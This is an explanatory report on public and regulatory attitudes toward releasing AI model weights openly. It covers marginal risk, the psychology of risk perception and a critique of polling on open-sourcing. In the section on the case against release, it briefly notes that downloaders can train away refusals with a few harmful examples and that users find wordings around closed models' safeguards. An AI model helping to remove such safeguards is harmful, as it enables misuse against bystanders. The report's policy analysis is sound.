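# Public and Regulatory Attitudes Toward Open Release of AI Model Weights

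## What open release of model weights means

An AI model like those that run chatbots consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a neural network, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the network's outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a paid service. Others release the weights openly, which means putting the file on the internet for anyone to download.

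An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a host. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether open release is acceptable. The question matters more now that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in July 2026.

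The files vary enormously in size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. At one byte per weight, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, though few people own the hardware needed to run the model. Hedlin notes that other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device. The file's value comes from the training that produced it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review commissioned by governments, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending for free.

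### What a downloaded model allows

Someone who uses a hosted model sends it text and gets text back. The company running the model decides which version to use, filters what goes in and out, can keep a log, and can close the user's account. Some companies also let other software send requests through an application programming interface (API), or let customers adjust the model to their own examples, but they do not give out the weights.

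A user who has the weights file can run the model offline and keep the same version indefinitely, so scientists can repeat an experiment even after the company has retired that model. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples they choose. They can compress it to fit cheaper hardware, examine its internal computations as it runs, and share the altered copy. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes how AI Singapore did much of this with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and produced a version for the languages of Southeast Asia.

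Running a model oneself also differs from using its developer's app in where the data goes. DeepSeek's app sends what a person types to DeepSeek, while running DeepSeek's weights on one's own computer keeps the text there. Many firms also rent out open-weight models on their own machines, in which case the host handles the data instead of the developer. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that it has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none. The two House committees involved accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Changing where a model runs does not fix flaws in its weights, which are present in every copy.

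Many people and organisations, including Artificial Analysis and People's Daily, call all open releases of weights "open source", but the term usually overstates what a developer has shared. In software, open source means that anyone can read, change and redistribute the code under a licence with few conditions. Most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see what went into it. Some developers also attach conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this as evidence that licence terms are hard to enforce. The weights matter most for questions of danger, because they are what a person needs to put the model to a new purpose.

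### Why nobody can take a release back

If the developer of a closed model finds a serious flaw, it can change the model on its servers for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't make people switch, and the old copies will still work.

Model hubs, the websites that store and distribute models, can delete a model's page. Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual misuse but will not stop a motivated person if somebody has saved the file or posted it elsewhere. Weights can also spread beyond a limited release. In March 2023, Meta tried to restrict its first LLaMA model to approved users, but the weights reached the public anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite the case as evidence that such restrictions achieve little.

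Up to a point, it makes sense for a company to delay releasing a model's weights, because it can still release them later but cannot recall them afterwards. In the meantime, though, everyone who would have made good use of the model goes without it. One compromise is to release in stages. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an example for other developers, though Z.ai staff are among the co-authors.

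### The case for and the case against

Supporters of open release make four main claims.

- **Access.** People who could never afford to train a large model can build on one, including speakers of languages that big companies neglect.
- **Competition.** Customers gain an alternative to a handful of suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues add that open release is unlikely to loosen the much tighter concentration in computing and chips.
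- **Control over data.** A hospital or a bank can use the model without sending its records to anyone.
- **Outside scrutiny.** Researchers can check a developer's claims, and some work on how models function internally is impossible without the weights. Publication permits such checking but does not guarantee that anyone does it.

Commercial interests influence the arguments on both sides. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open weights in July 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

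The case against rests on three properties of a published file.

- **Removable safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters around them. A downloader can leave out the filters and train the refusals away.
- **No monitoring.** The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or ban the abuser.
- **No recall.** If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its makers thought, it stays in circulation.

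There is some confusion about how much skill it takes to remove a model's safeguards. A small number of harmful training examples can be enough, according to Tse and colleagues, and even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. The largest models need more computing power to retrain, or even to run, than most individuals have. But this offers limited protection, because once one capable team has removed the safeguards and posted the result, people with no special skill can download it.

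The safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users find wordings that get around them, and some companies' fine-tuning services have let customers undo a hosted model's refusals. A fair comparison of open-weight and closed models takes these failures into account.

### Marginal risk

This comparison has a name in the literature. Marginal risk is the harm that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow:

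*marginal risk = harm with open release − harm without it*

People often forget that the risk added by releasing a model's weights depends on what information is already available. If a model can explain how a dangerous microbe spreads, but a library book explains it equally well, releasing the weights adds little risk, even if the model's answer looks alarming.

Releasing a model's weights can add more expected harm through a minor, common misuse than through a catastrophic one. Suppose a country worries about two misuses of a model that a developer is about to publish. The first is an attack on a city's water supply, which would do $10 billion of damage. The release raises the chance of an attack from 0.20 to 0.21 per cent a year, adding $1 million a year in expected damage. The increase is small because the necessary knowledge is already in textbooks and the hard part is getting materials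 and reaching the reservoir. The second misuse is sending fake invoices to small firms, which lose $400 on each one that succeeds. Closed services keep the number that succeed to 100,000 a year by cutting off customers who write invoices in bulk. The release raises that number to 250,000 because nobody monitors how the published model is used, adding $60 million a year in losses.

| Misuse | Yearly expected harm without release | Yearly expected harm with release | Marginal risk |
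|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the water supply | $20 million | $21 million | $1 million |
| Fake invoices | $40 million | $100 million | $60 million |

Releasing the weights adds sixty times as much risk from invoice fraud as from an attack on the water supply. This result is sensitive to the estimated chance of an attack. If the release raised that chance to 0.8 per cent instead of 0.21, the added risks would be equal, and above 0.8 per cent the attack would add more risk than the fraud. An accountant could count the fraudulent invoices, but nobody can observe the difference between 0.21 and 0.8 per cent for an event that may never have happened, so much of the real dispute is over estimates of this kind.

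Kapoor and colleagues, who gave the idea of marginal risk its best-known form, break the estimate into six steps. An analyst should identify the threat and the people behind it, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added harm, assess how easily new defences could counter it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own analysis of two cases, they found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They found considerable marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models could run on a laptop, anyone could tune them to a particular victim, and harm had already occurred. The software-flaw assessment dates from February 2024 and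 assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. Models have since become much better at hacking, so that assessment needs to be redone.

Even with better data, marginal risk would not capture how small increases add up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. In the invented country, twenty releases that each added 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a water attack would all look negligible, but together they would double it. Bengio and colleagues warn of this build-up. Marginal risk also leaves out benefits, so a release with a high marginal risk might still be worth making if its benefits outweighed that risk. The calculation also excludes dangers that nobody has thought of.

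### Who publishes weights

Most of the leading open-weight developers in late 2026 are Chinese. The top twelve entries in the Artificial Analysis ranking of large models all come from Chinese companies: Moonshot AI, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, InclusionAI, Xiaomi, Alibaba, StepFun and MiniMax. Outside China, OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and the French company Mistral has long published weights. The New York start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026 as an American competitor to the Chinese models (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*).

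*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main model hub, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua that cites the hub's own data, put the figure at 41 per cent for the year to July 2026. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reported that the five most-used models that month on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. None of these figures measures total use. A downloaded model may never be used or may serve millions of customers, and there is no central record of the models people run on their own machines.

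### From event to policy

Analysts try to estimate marginal risk, but voters and officials mostly act on perceived danger, which is how harmful they believe open release to be. A new rule usually follows an event, such as a break-in, a wave of faked images, or a scandal that makes users lose trust in a developer. News of the event raises or lowers perceived danger, and officials who share the new belief, or who answer to people who do, tighten the rules or leave them alone. News coverage can make perceived danger differ from measured harm. In the invented country, newspapers would give far more coverage to the threat to the reservoir than to the invoices.

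In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published their report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its foreword opens with the example of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A congressional committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying from them because the equipment was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The committees' chairmen expect the same to happen with open-weight models. They recommend that the country find out which Chinese models are already in use and build American ones to replace them.

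## How people judge the danger of a technology

Most people judge the danger of a technology differently from an engineer, who might multiply the chance of an accident by the number of people it would kill. Nuclear power often feels less safe than cars, for example, though cars kill and injure far more people each year. Psychologists began to study this mismatch in the 1970s, and much of the research on public fear of AI uses their methods.

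### Rating thirty hazards

At first, researchers tried to infer acceptable risk from history. The engineer Chauncey Starr argued in 1969 that societies find a roughly sensible balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error, so the historical record would show what people accept. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people directly. This way of measuring attitudes to hazards became known as the psychometric paradigm. Their respondents, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, skiing, vaccinations and nuclear power. The task had three parts:

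1. One group scored each item's risk of death, and another group scored its benefit to society. The lowest item got a 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky (or beneficial) got a 20.
2. Everyone then decided whether each item's current risk was acceptable. People who thought it too high wrote down how many times safer the item would have to become, and people who thought it needlessly low wrote down how much riskier it could be.
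3. Everyone rated each item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether the risk was voluntary, immediate, known to the people exposed, known to science, controllable and new, whether it killed people singly or in large numbers, whether people dreaded it, and whether an accident would probably be fatal.

The second part gives a multiplier, called the risk adjustment factor, for how much safer people want a technology to be. If people score the risk of driving at 50 and want it to be five times safer, the acceptable level is 50 ÷ 5 = 10. The instructions described an unacceptable risk as one that calls for serious action, such as legislation, so the multiplier is also a rough measure of how much people want regulation.

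### Dread and the unknown

Many of the nine scales overlapped. A hazard that people rated as new also tended to get high ratings for being involuntary and poorly understood. The researchers used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce the correlations among many ratings. Two factors captured 80 per cent of the variation in the nine scales. Later studies by the same group sorted the scales a little differently and settled on the names that people use today:

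- **Dread risk** is high when a hazard feels uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, provokes a gut-level fear, and puts the risks on different people from those who benefit.
- **Unknown risk** is high when a hazard is new and hard to observe, when its effects come late, and when neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well.

Nuclear power was extreme on both. In the 1978 data, people also tended to want bigger safety improvements for hazards they considered riskier. The correlation between perceived risk and the size of the desired improvement was 0.75 in one group and 0.66 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), a review in the journal *Science*, made the approach famous. He argued that the more the public dreads a hazard, the more strictly it wants the government to regulate it, while experts' ratings of risk mostly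 follow expected deaths.

### What later studies confirmed

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. People ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as 35 years earlier, and two similar factors again explained most of the variation. Nuclear power still had the highest dread rating but had fallen to tenth on the unknown factor. Apparently, people can become more familiar with a technology over several decades without becoming less afraid of it.

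The link between perceived risk and the wish for more safety did not reappear. The correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 items. Respondents rated handguns the riskiest item but, on average, considered that risk acceptable, while they wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer. These answers suggest that people find the multiplier question hard. Fox-Glassman and Weber also point out that many of the 30 items had become safer since 1978, and that the original respondents were unusually environmentally minded. Whatever the reason, the claim that dread produces demand for regulation is less well supported than its fame suggests.

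The replication also found that dread raised perceived risk, as expected, but that a high score on the unknown factor lowered it by about as much. This complicates the idea that people fear what they don't understand. People see handguns, smoking and firefighting as very dangerous partly because they know how each can kill.

Another criticism is that the 1978 method averages everyone's ratings of each hazard before looking for patterns among the hazards, which can make individual people look more consistent than they are. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) tested this on 382 people with an updated list that included novel hazards. They found the two factors clearly in the averages, but only modest support for them in individual people's ratings. The factors therefore describe how hazards differ better than they describe how any one person thinks.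 Fox-Glassman and Weber accept this limitation but think a broad view of many technologies at once is still worth having.

Ratings also depend on which other risks the survey includes. A reviewer for Peer Community In, a service that reviews research plans, raised this objection. People may rate a chatbot as less dangerous when it is listed with nuclear power than when it is listed with bicycles, so a score has little meaning outside its own survey.

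### Why useful things seem safe

In the 1978 study, different people judged risk and benefit, and Fox-Glassman and Weber report no significant relationship between the two, either then or in 2013. But when the same people judge both, they often show a strong tendency to think that the things they consider useful are also safe. This is strange because risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, since societies tolerate some dangerous activities because they are useful and tend to ban those that are dangerous and useless.

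In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) suggest that the pattern comes from a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it. They reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on this feeling because they have less time to weigh the arguments. To test this, they asked 54 students in Australia to rate 23 items, and gave about half the students only 5.2 seconds for each rating.

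For each item, the researchers then checked whether the students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 among the hurried students and close to zero among the others. The researchers also calculated the correlation within each student's own set of ratings. There the difference was smaller, −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, and only borderline significant.

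In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, and found that their view of the other changed too. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, each of whom read about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, and found most of the same effects. People who read that a technology was riskier than they had thought also came to see it as less useful. The exception was that reading about low benefits did not make people think a technology was riskier.

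It is less certain that feelings cause the effect. Efendić and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original showed that the information changed people's judgements by changing their feelings. People might instead decide whether a technology is good or bad on balance and answer both questions accordingly. The time-pressure experiment is the best evidence against this explanation, since hurrying should weaken careful reasoning, but the experiment was small. In another experiment by Efendić, with 143 people, risk judgements were more strongly linked to how easily people recalled cases of a hazard than to how they felt about it, according to Newswise. Recalling cases also changed how people felt about the hazard, so a vivid incident could affect risk judgements through both ease of recall and feeling.

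### Why trust is easier to lose

People who can't check a technology for themselves have to rely on whoever runs it. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their home. The students rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Bad news, such as officials falsifying safety records, had a much larger effect than good news. The only good news that had a strong effect on many students was that a local board had gained the power to shut the plant down.

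Slovic gave several reasons for this. Newspapers can report an accident or a lie because it is a definite event, whereas safe operation is a long period without one. People also tend to find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Once they distrust an organisation, they avoid contact with it that might change their minds.

One objection to Slovic's result is that the good and bad items were not equally big. Falsifying records is a serious offence, while a year without incident is normal for a power plant. Many people also disliked nuclear power already and may have given more weight to news that fitted their opinion. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested this second explanation in Britain with genetically modified food. People with firm views mostly interpreted events to suit those views, but bad news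 still counted for more among people in the middle. Slovic's result is therefore most likely to apply to a technology on which many people are undecided.

### How alarm spreads

Ratings and experiments record what individuals think at one moment. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why an event that experts consider minor can alarm a whole country. They borrowed from communications theory the idea that a signal gets stronger or weaker as it passes from one transmitter to the next. In their account, scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and groups of friends act as "amplification stations". Each takes in only part of the information, interprets it, and passes on a new version.

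Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. They thought the escaped radioactivity would probably kill nobody, and they traced two stages of amplification between the accident and its much larger consequences.

The first stage is the flow of information. Heavy coverage can raise alarm even if each story is accurate, because it keeps attention on the subject and reminds people of earlier failures. Public disagreement among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic reports add to the alarm. During the accident, the public heard that a hydrogen bubble could explode within two days and blow the top off the reactor. People also already associated nuclear power with the mushroom cloud.

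In the second stage, the response, people use mental shortcuts to decide how worried to be, and political groups fit the issue into their existing quarrels. A place or an industry can acquire a stigma that makes people avoid it altogether. People also treat an accident as a signal of what might come next. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little lasting alarm because people understand trains, whereas they see a small accident at a reactor as a sign that the people in charge do not have control of it and that a worse one may follow.

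The accident devastated the company that owned the plant. Governments tightened regulation of the whole industry, opposition to nuclear power grew, and reactors around the world operated less. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that the accident even made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. The alarm may also have increased the physical danger, because operators shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of operation.

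A safety problem can also hurt competitors who did nothing wrong. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

The process can also make people less worried about a danger, which the framework calls attenuation. The public showed little concern about radon gas in homes or driving without a seat belt, though both dangers were well documented. In such cases, people may not demand protection they need.

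In *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity*, Steve Rayner (1988) objected that the word "amplification" implies a true level of risk that society then distorts. Kasperson and colleagues had expressly denied that any such division between true and distorted risk exists. But they set out to explain why risks that experts consider minor get such a large response, so in practice they used expert estimates as the baseline. Comparing public alarm with expert estimates can be useful even when the experts turn out to be wrong, as long as nobody treats their estimates as the truth.

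A more serious problem is that the framework can explain almost any outcome, because the stations can be said to have amplified any alarm that grows and attenuated any that fades. Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict public reactions. Even in the Three Mile Island example, the accident cannot explain the industry's whole decline, because American utilities had already cut back sharply on ordering reactors before 1979, as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly. The framework works better as a checklist for tracing what happened after an event than as a way of forecasting what will happen.

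### Applying these ideas to AI

Recent studies of AI have borrowed parts of this research, though few have repeated the full 1978 procedure. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults conducted in October 2025. Nearly half (48.6 per cent) rated AI as highly risky for society, but only 24.1 per cent thought it highly risky for themselves. About a quarter expected large benefits for society, and a similar share expected them for themselves. Perhaps people feel that they can control their own use of AI but not what others do with it. The survey did not test that explanation, but some of its other questions relate to control and uncertainty. Only 22.3 per cent agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 69.5 per cent expected the use of AI in science and technology to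 have unintended harmful side effects.

Many people have mixed feelings about AI that can't be described well as simply good or bad. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that, of 2,002 British adults surveyed in December 2025, 77 per cent were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70 per cent were worried about the risks, so at least 47 per cent were both. This doesn't refute the affect heuristic, which only requires that people who see more benefit tend to see less risk.

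Warnings that AI could destroy humanity do not seem to distract the public from the harm AI already does, though some researchers and campaigners worry that they do. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich, where they work, reports that people who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present-day problems.

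In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios in which an imaginary chatbot failed in one of 12 ways. Participants readily recognised failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, in a developer's choices about design and release, such as collecting training data improperly. This finding bears directly on open release because publishing the weights is also a choice a developer makes before any user sees an answer.

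### Where open release might fall on the scales

None of these AI studies asked people to rate open release itself, so the following placement on the 1978 scales is inferred from the features of open-weight models. It is made from the point of view of a bystander who could be harmed by someone else's use of a model.

| Scale | Likely rating of open release | Difference from a closed model |
|---|---|---|
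| Voluntary | Involuntary, since the victim of a faked image did not choose the risk | Small |
| Immediate | Often delayed, since old copies stay in use for years | Moderate |
| Known to those exposed | Poorly known, since victims rarely learn which model someone used | Small |
| Known to science | Partly known, since testers cannot examine every altered copy | Moderate |
| Controllable | Hard to control, since nobody can recall the file | Large |
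| New | New | Small |
| Catastrophic, dreaded, fatal | Low for invoice fraud, high for a biological weapon | Depends on the misuse |

Open release would probably score high on the unknown factor, but so would AI in general. The clearest difference between open-weight and closed models is control, which later studies place on the dread factor. That would make open release seem more dangerous to a bystander, such as a person shown in a faked photograph. Someone who runs the model, such as a hospital manager, might see open release as less dangerous, because having the weights gives the user more control over the data and over which version to keep.

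The rest of the dread score depends on which misuse comes to mind. Someone who pictures an engineered disease that causes mass death is likely to give a higher score than someone who pictures fake invoices, a common crime that costs victims money. News coverage can change which misuse people picture even if the models stay the same. General attitudes to technology will also matter. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) notes that people who feel threatened by one kind of technology tend to be uneasy about others, so some opposition to open release may be opposition to AI in general.

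Researchers could test this placement by describing the same model to two groups and asking both to rate it on the nine scales. They would tell one group that anyone can download the model and the other that people can use it only through the company's website. If people overlook the release of weights as readily as Li and colleagues' participants overlooked other early choices, the two groups would give similar ratings unless the researchers explained what downloading a model allows.

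## What surveys show about public views of open release

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI but rarely about open release. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, last updated January 2024) covers 45 surveys that the research group considered high-quality, but its summaries mention only one question about open-sourcing. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for caution, commissioned that question and most later questions on the subject. The evidence therefore comes mainly from one side of the debate, and most of it predates the models people now argue about.

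The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, a press release from September 2023, describes a plan to use polling to show politicians that the public wants regulation and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". An advocacy group can still run an honest poll, but it chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish. AI Impacts warns that some other pollsters on its list may decide whether to release a survey based on the results.

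### The questions that mention open release

In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute had the polling company YouGov ask 1,118 voters whether "we should open source powerful AI models". After reading brief arguments, 47 per cent were against, 23 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent took neither side. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* presented this as two-to-one opposition. In a note at the end, the institute explained that open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights. It expected few respondents to know what weights are, so it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision".

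The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, dated 3 May and probably from 2024, defined open-source models as those "where the code is public, so anyone can use and alter them". This definition fits ordinary software better than AI models, whose code is of little use without the weights. Respondents then read that supporters think open-sourcing spreads the power and benefits of AI among the masses instead of leaving them with a few entities. They also read that opponents think the models are becoming dangerous and that bad actors could use them to build biological weapons or spread propaganda. When asked about open-sourcing powerful models, 15 per cent said yes, 56 per cent said no and 29 per cent didn't know.

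The question presented both sides, but its arguments were not equally vivid. Few things are more frightening than a biological weapon, while "democratizes AI" is abstract, and the question left out practical benefits of open release such as lower prices and letting a hospital keep its records on its own computers. The word "powerful" also matters a good deal, because someone could want to keep the most capable models closed but not object to publishing small ones that run on a phone.

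Opposition was nine points higher in the later poll, a larger difference than the stated margins of error would easily explain. Public opinion may not have changed that much, however, because the institute used different panels of respondents and may also have used different arguments. The May poll also has an unusually wide margin of error for its size, 4.9 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 400 people would give. Its party figures need even more caution. Republicans opposed open-sourcing by 74 per cent to 5, and Democrats by 48 to 25. But the Republicans in that sample were wary of AI in general. Of these, 76 per cent agreed that it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI's progress, compared with 43 per cent of Democrats. In the institute's June 2026 poll, Democrats were the more worried party.

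Two more polls followed in the summer of 2024. TIME reported on the one from late June and wrote that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no figure. On a related question, it reported that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach that prevents the release of tools terrorists and foreign adversaries could use over moving as fast as possible to be first. This is close to a question about open release, but its wording includes the harm, and few people would favour release on those terms.

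The July poll tested an argument by JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, that open source is a remedy for political bias in AI. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reported that only 31 per cent of Trump voters agreed with him. The institute also asked people to choose between more secure models that would guard against competition from China and less secure models that might be better for free speech. The more secure models led by 43 points. Robertson took this as a sign that few people share the free-speech case for open-source AI, but the question assumed that the free-speech models were less secure, which supporters and opponents of open release dispute.

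The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* from January 2025 include an item on whether Congress should make it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries. Open source was a minor part of the question. Respondents read, among other objections, that a ban would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source models. Even so, 63 per cent supported the ban and 15 per cent opposed it.

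The clearest result in favour of openness comes from an online poll by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, which has an interest in that result. *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026), a German-language report on the poll, was published in July 2026, when Washington was planning restrictions on Chinese AI companies. It reports that 89.6 per cent of participants agreed that AI models can develop quickly only through open use, and 82.1 per cent agreed that holding back foreign AI companies or limiting open models in the name of security would harm AI everywhere. The 4,717 participants were visitors to CGTN's English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian platforms who chose to answer within a 24-hour period, so the results do not indicate public opinion in any country.

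| Date | Sponsor and sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI Policy Institute; 1,118 US voters | Should we open source powerful AI models? | 23% yes, 47% no |
| May, probably 2024 | AI Policy Institute; 1,053 US respondents | The same, with a definition and arguments | 15% yes, 56% no, 29% don't know |
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME; 1,040 Americans | Not printed | "Broadly skeptical", no figure |
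| July 2024 | AI Policy Institute, reported by Robertson; nearly 1,000 US respondents | More secure models, or less secure ones that might protect free speech? | More secure ahead by 43 points |
| January 2025 | AI Policy Institute; 1,228 US respondents | Ban exports of powerful models to adversaries? (Harm to open source is among the objections) | 63% yes, 15% no, 23% don't know |
| July 2026 | CGTN, in *CGTN-Umfrage*; 4,717 self-selected web users | Does limiting foreign AI firms or open models for security reasons harm AI everywhere? | 82.1% agree |

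No representative survey from 2026 appears to ask about open-weight models, or about whether Americans should be free to use Chinese ones. The AI Policy Institute seems to have stopped asking about open release. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) report 35 questions put to 1,007 likely voters in June, none of which mentions the subject. Since the 2023 and 2024 surveys, Chinese open-weight models have become much more capable and American companies have adopted them widely, so the figures from those years are best read as a record of opinion at the time.

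### How wording moves the answers

So few polls cover open release that it's hard to tell directly how much their wording affected the answers, but a better-studied case gives some idea. In March 2023, more than 1,000 people in technology signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, and several pollsters asked Americans whether they agreed.

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April. Its question opened with the number of technology leaders who had signed and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", with nothing from anyone who disagreed. Support came to 69 per cent. AI Impacts lists the versions that followed:

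| Date in 2023 | How pollsters put the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | After a message in favour of a pause | 69% | 13% |
| 11 April | In a follow-up survey with modified questions | 58% | 23% |
| 14 April | After messages for and against | 51% | 25% |
| 21 July | As a "legally enforced pause" on advanced research | 49% | 25% |

Support for a pause fell by 18 points in eleven days, and so many people are unlikely to have changed their minds about AI in that time. When YouGov asked about a pause again in June and August, support was 56 and 58 per cent, close to its figure for 11 April. The samples and pollsters differed as well as the wording, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording, but it suggests that a one-sided introduction can add ten points or more to support. A shift of ten points from one side to the other would nearly close the 24-point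 gap on open-sourcing found in September 2023.

The alternative offered can affect answers even more than how the question is introduced. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute described a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban was chosen by 63 per cent of respondents when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21 per cent when it was mandatory safety measures. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the poll, interprets the first figure more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition, which seems right.

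The institute's questions on open-sourcing offered only yes, no and don't know as answers. Anyone who would accept publication after outside testing, or after a few months of limited access, could not say so. Some of the 56 per cent who said no in May may have held this view, as may some of those who said yes. Nobody can work out from the published figures how many did, though a regulator would most want to know this because staged release is one of the main compromises under discussion.

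Small changes in wording also make trends hard to interpret. In January 2025, 52 per cent of respondents ranked keeping powerful models from "America's enemies" above giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. By June 2026 the figure was 71 per cent. Concern about security may have risen a lot, but the institute had also added "and maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the first option, so people who simply wanted the country to stay ahead now had a reason to choose it.

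### What happens to "don't know"

In the September 2023 poll, 47 per cent of voters opposed open-sourcing, 23 per cent favoured it and 30 per cent took neither side. It is accurate to report either that fewer than half of voters opposed open-sourcing or that two-thirds of those who took a side did (47 ÷ 70 = 67 per cent). If the remaining 30 per cent had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the result would have been 62 to 38 against. If they had all chosen in favour, it would have been 53 to 47 in favour.

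Pollsters who leave out the "don't know" option effectively make this choice for their respondents. In the same September poll, 68 per cent of voters thought that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, and 31 per cent thought they were acting out of self-interest, so hardly anyone was recorded as unsure. Verasight asked 1,690 adults a similar question with more options in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Only 9 per cent thought that the regulations AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they mainly benefit the companies by blocking competition. Another 15 per cent thought both motives counted equally, and 33 per cent were unsure.

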